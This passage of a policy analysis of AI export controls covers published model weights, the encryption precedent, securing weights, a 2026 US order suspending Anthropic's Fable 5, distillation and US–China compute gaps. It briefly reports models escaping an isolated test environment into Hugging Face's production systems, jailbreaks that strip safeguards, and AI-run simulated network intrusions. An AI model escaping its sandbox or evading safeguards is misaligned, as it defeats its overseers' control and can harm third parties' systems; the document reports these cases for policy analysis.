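Critics saw these exemptions as an incentive to publish weights. For example, a developer in Abu Dhabi that had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to give the weights to one bank in Brazil, and should have expected a refusal. It would have needed no licence to put the same weights on a public website, where the Chinese army could download them. If anyone else, including a Chinese company, had published a model's weights, that could also have relaxed the control on American weights.

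The incentive to publish weights rather than apply for a licence was probably weak for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. Publishing would have cost them far more than a licence application. The incentive was stronger for developers that make their money elsewhere, such as from cloud services, and for governments that want influence more than revenue.

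BIS chose not to control published weights and defended the choice. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. That judgement was reasonable in January 2025, but it depended on published models staying well behind unpublished ones.

Even if its developer had kept its weights secret, a model about as strong as K3 could well have stayed under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would have reached the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what Moonshot reported for K2. Later stages of training add to the total, and Moonshot may have used far more text for K3 than for K2.

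BIS also argued that access to weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards against dangerous requests. Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own service for customising models, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. Gomes is right that closed models are vulnerable too, but OpenAI can monitor that service, close an account or withdraw the feature, whereas Moonshot has no such control over a copy of K3 on someone else's server.

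No exporter had to apply for a licence under ECCN 4E091, the control entry for model weights, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight, the rule of 19 November 2026 removed that entry and the foreign direct product rule for weights. It also removed the licence exception that contained the security conditions for weights stored abroad. BIS can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

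By July 2026, published weights were a political question again. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* describes an open letter of 24 July that urged Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. The letter's corporate backers reportedly doubled from 25 to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google, but not Amazon or Anthropic. White House officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Moonshot had not responded publicly. Even if the accusations are true, Washington could not withdraw the published weights, though it could punish Moonshot or forbid American companies to host K3.

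### The dispute over encryption

The United States had already tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software, which anyone could copy. In the early 1990s the software was still on the US munitions list, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Others posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

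In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, because US export controls did not restrict printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that source code of this kind was a form of expression, and that the licensing system was therefore an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government largely relented and allowed people to export published source code if they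 notified the government.

The comparison works well for published weights. A government that tries to recall a file from the internet will probably fail, and the exemption in ECCN 4E091 suggests that BIS knew this. For weights that are still secret, the comparison fails in several ways.

The mathematics of encryption was public. A competent programmer in Moscow could read the papers and write a program as strong as PGP, so the export control withheld very little. But nobody can write out the weights of a leading model from a description of it. They come from a long training run on thousands of chips, and a rival with neither the file nor the chips can't get the model.

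Anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on any home computer, but a person with a copy of K3 still needs about twenty AI chips to run it well.

The legal argument is also less certain for weights. The judges in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that programmers write source code for each other to read, and they limited their opinion to source code. Weights are trillions of numbers that no human wrote or can read. A developer could argue that publishing them is scientific communication, but the withdrawn opinion would give that argument little support.

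Finally, the interests are different. Software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell strong encryption abroad and lobbied against the rules for years. Developers of closed models would keep their weights secret for commercial reasons even without export controls. The signatories of the July 2026 letter look more like the 1990s software companies.

### Guarding weights before release

Until a developer releases its model's weights, they are stored in a limited number of places that it can guard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

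| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

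The report's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. Keeping fewer copies conflicts with running a popular service. A developer that serves a model of K3's size on 50,000 chips, with twenty chips per copy, runs 2,500 copies at once, perhaps in several countries.

The size of the file, however, helps the defenders. Twenty chips that together produce 20,000 pieces of text a second send out only about 80,000 bytes a second, or 0.64 megabits. If the operator limits its outgoing connection to 1 megabit a second, a thief who took over the entire connection would need about 144 days to send out 1.56 terabytes. Anthropic described a limit of this sort in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3, but such a limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

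AI developers rarely say which RAND security level they meet. Anthropic said its ASL-3 standard should protect its weights against most attackers but excluded the most sophisticated state-backed ones, which puts the standard somewhere around RAND's SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind recommends particular RAND levels for models that reach certain danger thresholds, and adds that one developer's security does much less good if the others do not match it. No leading developer appears to have claimed publicly that it meets SL5, and outsiders have little way to check the more modest claims.

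In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and had reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including inadequate isolation. Nobody stole weights, but a developer that misjudges the isolation of a test environment may also misjudge the isolation of its weights.

AI may also make RAND's levels out of date, because the levels describe attackers partly by their budgets and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that one full attempt by an AI model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. No public model had yet completed the attack, and a developer's defences should be far better than the simulated company's. Still, an attacker with $1 million can now make many more attempts than RAND had in mind when it wrote the levels.

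Against China's intelligence services, then, developers seem able to make theft slow, expensive and risky, but they don't claim to make it impossible.

### How long the secret has to last

Protecting model weights may be worthwhile even if they eventually leak, because newer models quickly overtake each leading model, and most of its commercial and strategic value is gone within a year or two. If a developer faces one serious theft attempt a month and its defences stop 99 out of 100, its weights have about an 89 per cent chance of staying secret for a year but only a 30 per cent chance of staying secret for ten. The ten-year figure would be alarming for a warhead design, but it matters much less for a model that nobody would still want to use.

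This is a good reply where the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but a much weaker one where the fear is misuse. BIS worried that a terrorist group with a stolen model would have permanent access to its capabilities, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so when it is three generations old. Some dangers do fade, because software companies can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an old one would exploit. That takes time, though, and many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Defences against a new disease take longer to build.

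The file also contains only part of what its makers know. Moonshot chose to publish K3, but it has not released the complete training data or every part of the training process, as Digital Trends points out. A thief would typically get less than Moonshot released. The weights do not record which experiments failed, how the engineers cleaned the data or how they kept thousands of chips working together for months. A stolen model also becomes outdated as the company that made it builds new ones.

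Stolen weights help their new owner develop the next product more than most stolen goods would. A company cannot use a stolen chip to make another chip, but it can adapt a stolen model cheaply, train other models on its answers and use it to write the software for a successor. How much a stolen model helps depends on the supply of chips. A country with few chips would have to steal each new generation of models, whereas one with plenty could use the first stolen model to speed up its own research.

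## Controlling a model that is offered as a service

Most people who use a leading AI model never receive its weights. They send questions to servers that the developer owns or rents, the model runs there, and only the answers come back. Other companies' software can send requests automatically through an application programming interface (API). As long as the developer keeps the weights secret, everyone else needs those servers to use the model, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

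In June 2026 the US government used this dependence to close off two models, and it took only hours.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a few days before the US government restricted its export. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially the company's Mythos model with added guardrails, which are meant to refuse dangerous requests such as help with breaking into computer systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to release them to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to The Straits Times.

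Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An IP address suggests which country a user is in but not their citizenship, so a Canadian visiting Boston looks the same as an American there. Many people also use a model through another company's product, and the developer may know only that company. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its older models available.

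On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Miller. DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

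As a chokepoint, the service was very easy to close, because every request had to pass through servers that Anthropic could switch off without the agreement of any Dutch or Malaysian official. Its serious weakness was that the company could not shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans too.

### The reasons given

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the fullest official-sounding account, from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's guardrails, that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

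Press reports identify the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a researcher's finding. Another report says officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The evidence for this is much weaker. Hoefer notes that the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

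Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but officials would have been more credible if they had published a standard and applied it to Anthropic's competitors.

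Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the facts. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, but argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

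The two accounts are partly compatible. A trick that exposes minor flaws in one demonstration might expose serious ones in another, and the public cannot judge how serious the flaws were without seeing the demonstration. Both sides also had a lot at stake. Anthropic, recently valued at more than $900 billion, had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

They also disagreed about what would justify a control. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. Under a test of added risk, a control is justified if the model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere. Under a test of capability, it is justified if the model can do something dangerous, even if an adversary could get the same help elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 can do the same work, withholding Fable 5 denies an adversary little. Hoefer's best argument for the capability test is that a government cannot take a capability back once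 it has spread. This is a strong argument for controlling weights before publication, but a weaker one for controlling a service, because the developer can still cut off access later, though it cannot take back the answers it has already sent.

### What was the export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b), is the military-intelligence clause described earlier. It is an odd basis for a worldwide order because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

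Both grounds also assume that something is exported. Rozenshtein considers whether that is the weights, the answers, or access to the running model. Hypothetical cases show that the choice matters in practice.

| Case | If the weights are the export | If the answer is the export | If access is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French engineer in San Francisco works on the weights | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
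| A user in Lyon receives working attack code | Not covered | Covered, if the code helps make or use a controlled item | Covered |
| A user in Lyon receives a translated letter | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Canadian visitor in Boston opens an account | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Weights fit the law best because they are a definite thing that one person can hand to another, but users of the service never receive them. A control on weights would stop Anthropic from copying them to a foreign data centre, and it would require licences for foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees could include the researchers needed to repair the guardrails.

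The argument that export controls cover a model's answers rests on the legal definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that explains how to build one could be controlled technology, and the developer clearly releases it to the user. However, Lutnick named the models in his letter, not any type of answer, and he did not say which controlled items the answers would help to make. A developer could also comply by filtering out the dangerous answers, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense under this argument only if the filters did not work. The dispute over the jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as technically.

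Access is the broadest theory and the closest to the letter's wording, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with BIS's past statements. The 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing, and another from 2011, treat remote use as a service, not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said "potential access" to technology was not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. According to WilmerHale, the bill had still not become law in November.

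The government's best reply is probably that if a rival can train a similar model on enough of Fable's answers, selling access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled programs, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code. The comparison fits the wording of the rules, but it is weaker as policy because copying a model through its answers may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

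Mayer Brown warns that if access does count as an export, BIS could require licences for any cloud product with AI in it, such as a tool that searches a company's software for flaws. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

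BIS can still send such letters. In November 2026 it removed ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control on weights, but a letter under section 744.22(b) can cover an item that is not on any list. That month BIS also chose a firmer legal basis for its licence requirement on rented chips, tying it mainly to the hardware. It has no such basis for controlling a model that runs on servers in the United States.

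Developers may also restrict access without being ordered to. On 26 June another company said it had first released its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Such an arrangement achieves much of what the June letter did without requiring anyone to identify what was exported.

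### Distillation

Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, a competitor can learn from the millions of answers the developer's model gives. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce text similar to the rest. The procedure is the same as in ordinary training, but with worked examples instead of web pages. The competitor can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, so that training reinforces the good ones.

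The technique is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) treats the boundary between standard practice and theft as disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is one request and its answer.

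| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as many accounts sending near-identical requests at coordinated times. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

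These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic published a summary of its evidence but not its logs, and it openly uses the allegations to argue for tighter chip controls. But others made similar allegations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the House committee on China the same month, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts targeting the reasoning of its Gemini models. The White House accusation about Kimi K3 followed in July.

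The number of exchanges does not show how much ability the accused companies gained. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens. That average is a guess and could be several times too low for long coding tasks. Moonshot trained its earlier model K2 on roughly 16 trillion tokens, so the collected answers would add about 0.04 per cent. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training run, but it could matter in the later stages, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to teach particular skills.

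Published experiments suggest that training a model on a stronger model's answers works well in mathematics. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a smaller existing model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47 per cent. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times the number of examples in that experiment, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth.

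*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found much smaller gains from training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and hardly improved on tasks that the examples did not cover. The two results are consistent if distillation gives an already capable model specific, well-covered skills, such as coding and tool use, but does little for general knowledge. DeepSeek's experiment also had the advantage that R1's full reasoning was available for training. Developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning, which may be why Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's.

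A nationality rule like the one in June would probably do little to stop this. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the accused developers allegedly got in through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Customers who give false names would also lie about their nationality, so the rule would mostly burden honest foreign users. Checking identities and watching for suspicious patterns would help more. Even shutting down the service only prevents new copying, since the distiller keeps every answer it has already saved.

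### Allies without access

The order made no exception for allies, so businesses and public bodies in friendly countries lost Fable 5 without warning, some in the middle of a task. Woodward and Rogoyski say these customers had no contractual remedy. Companies usually plan for a supplier's computers to fail, but few had planned for the law to forbid a supplier from serving them.

President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a misguided one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, given that American users lost the models too. But a ministry deciding what to build its systems on still has reason to worry, because a shutdown would interrupt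 its work whatever the motive, and because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately limited the accuracy of civilian GPS until 2000, and even afterwards it could deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars.

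Leading AI models are harder to duplicate than satellite navigation systems because a model falls behind within a year or two, while a navigation system stays useful for many years. If the cost of a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, a country that can just afford one today will need 8 to 43 times as much money to afford one three years from now. They advise most states to run models at home, share the cost of larger projects with neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access.

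An open-weight model is the obvious backup, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already holds. It is not yet an equal substitute for the most demanding work, though the difference may hardly matter for translation or office work. In the simulated attack described earlier, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than these figures imply.

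The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese suppliers for this reason. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic sources, though it is too early to tell how many will switch. Those who do would exchange one dependence for another. Beijing cannot recall K3, but it could stop Chinese developers from publishing their next models. A government that runs K3 itself also needs advanced chips, and most suitable chips are subject to US export rules.

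A guarantee of access would be cheaper than a national model, but it has to come from the US government. Anthropic could promise a European ministry uninterrupted service and still have to break that promise the day it received a US order to cut off access. A written commitment from the US government to give allies notice, or to exempt their public services from future orders, would be worth more, though a later administration could abandon it. Until such a commitment exists, a cautious ministry would keep a second model installed and regularly test whether its staff can work with it.

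## Does denying compute slow a rival?

The order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China for more than four years, in the hope that Chinese developers will fall further behind, or at least not catch up. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute.
2. Export controls leave the rival with less compute than it would otherwise have.
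3. The rival cannot make up the loss by other means, such as better algorithms or its own chips.
4. The resulting delay is long enough to matter.

All four are matters of degree, so most of the useful evidence is about how much.

### Compute, efficiency and the size of a lead

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, training the largest models would take roughly 3,000 times as much computation as it does today.

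Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that progress increasingly comes from more efficient algorithms. Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports the objection. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch's figure for GPT-4, a far weaker model released more than three years earlier. Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train K3, so Cunningham used a figure from another Chinese model, and the estimate could be well off.

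Nobody knows how fast training efficiency improves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is roughly a threefold saving a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and also finds a median of about tenfold, but its results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The rate is hard to estimate partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, which these estimates count as efficiency.

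Efficiency gains also help the side with more chips. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the rival has one. If a new method halves the compute needed for any given result, the leader can do what previously required twenty units and the rival can do what required two, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

The time that this factor buys does change. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves by a factor e, its "effective compute" grows by 5e a year. A rival with G times less compute, the same methods and the same growth is then behind by

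months = 12 × ln(G) / ln(5e)

| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Months behind if e = 2 | If e = 10 | If e = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| A seventh | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A tenth | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Faster efficiency gains shorten the delay caused by a given shortage of chips, but the leader also makes more progress in each month of that delay. If the rival's supply of chips grows more slowly than the leader's, its relative shortage grows every year and the delay lengthens.

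Some algorithmic improvements save a greater share of computation in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. This favours whoever has enough compute for the larger run, but the biggest of these experiments were more than ten million times smaller than K3's estimated run.

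Matching a result takes less compute than reaching it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A follower knows what is possible, can read published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. These advantages make it hard to keep a rival far behind, but they do less to help the rival take the lead, because a leader has nobody to copy.

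### How much compute China has

Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count of large machines by location, put the US share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

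ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything that Chinese companies can use, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

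ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute, including rented chips. A colleague independently got nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, though ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude. Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the total, and BIS can now regulate them through its November 2026 rule.

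The number of chips a country can gather for one developer may matter more than its national total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that China only needs to gather enough of them in one place for one developer to match the leaders. According to the paper, China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and might keep up as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. The paper predicted that this approach would fail by 2030, when a single model might require millions of chips.

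Chinese companies do not appear to have concentrated their chips to that extent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch puts this at 7 per cent of the total at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, but the share would be closer to 5 per cent using Epoch's latest figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Researchers could be missing larger Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for China's clusters as lower bounds, and CSIS suggests that China could hide a cluster's power use at an aluminium smelter.

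It is harder to say how much of the shortfall is due to the controls, because Chinese AI companies also have less money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies like these would have fewer chips than Anthropic even without the controls.

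The controls clearly matter to China's internet giants. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s while they could, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have gone to South-East Asia for chips they are not allowed to import. Buyers would hardly pay smugglers' prices if they could get all the chips they wanted legally. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On ChinaTalk's figures, those chips would roughly double the computing power China has now.

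The Chinese government also caused some of the shortage by restricting imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025.

### What Chinese developers do with fewer chips

Several Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Moonshot's staff said in an online Q&A in November 2025 that they used H800s, and that American competitors had better chips and more of them. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 per cent or less that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. eWeek's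 *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes other Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that month.

A shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker product, so these statements are not neutral. But DeepSeek's admission is more believable because it appeared in a paper meant to show the model at its best.

The leading Chinese models of 2026 seem to have used different mixtures of chips:

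| Model | Chips | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Huawei Ascend for serving users and for some training | Huawei has not said which stage of training |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | More than 50,000 Chinese accelerators for the whole training run | Meituan's own claim, consistent with the model's design |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Probably Nvidia | US officials allege that the chips were restricted ones |

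The most important case for the argument is LongCat 2.0, which suggests that China can train a large model without American chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says the model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. On such chips, the run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat 2.0 is much weaker than the leading models, but K3 would have needed only a little over twice as much computation.

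Chinese developers have saved computation mainly through the mixture-of-experts design. Meituan's LongCat uses an average of 48 billion of its weights for each token, so training took about 3 per cent of the computation it would have needed with every weight active. Meituan also says that rearranging the connections between its chips made training about 30 per cent faster.

Publishing weights is another way to cope with limited compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open approach helps its developers work close to the frontier because wide use of their models leads to further improvements. Developers on Hugging Face have made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. American companies can also learn from published Chinese methods, so both sides gain efficiency.

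Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training. In a leaked meeting with investors in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where memory speed matters most. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, in a cluster of 50,000, could complete a training run of K3's size in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

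The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computation that goes into a model, since developers first test designs and data on smaller models. A team that waits weeks for each large experiment can try fewer ideas than one that waits days. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

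A rival could replace the lost compute with Huawei chips, but those chips would then be unavailable for other uses. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a programme on the scale of K3. Huawei could supply one such programme, but several at once would compete for chips with each other and with the services that answer users.

### Measured gaps between models

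On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute puts this gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

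A gap in months can mean either how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch's figure of four months is the first kind. For the second, the open models were 8 points behind on the index, and at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

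The comparison also depends on the task. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivals Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American cyber tests described earlier, so Amodei may still have been right.

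Neither the open-closed gap nor the cyber figure measures the effect of export controls. Developers choose whether to release their models openly, so the open-closed gap can widen without any shortage of chips, as it does when an American company publishes last year's model or a Chinese company keeps its best model closed. Performance on cyber tasks depends partly on what a developer chose to train for and how many attempts the testers allow. The gap between Chinese and American models is a closer measure, but it also reflects money, talent, data and distillation.

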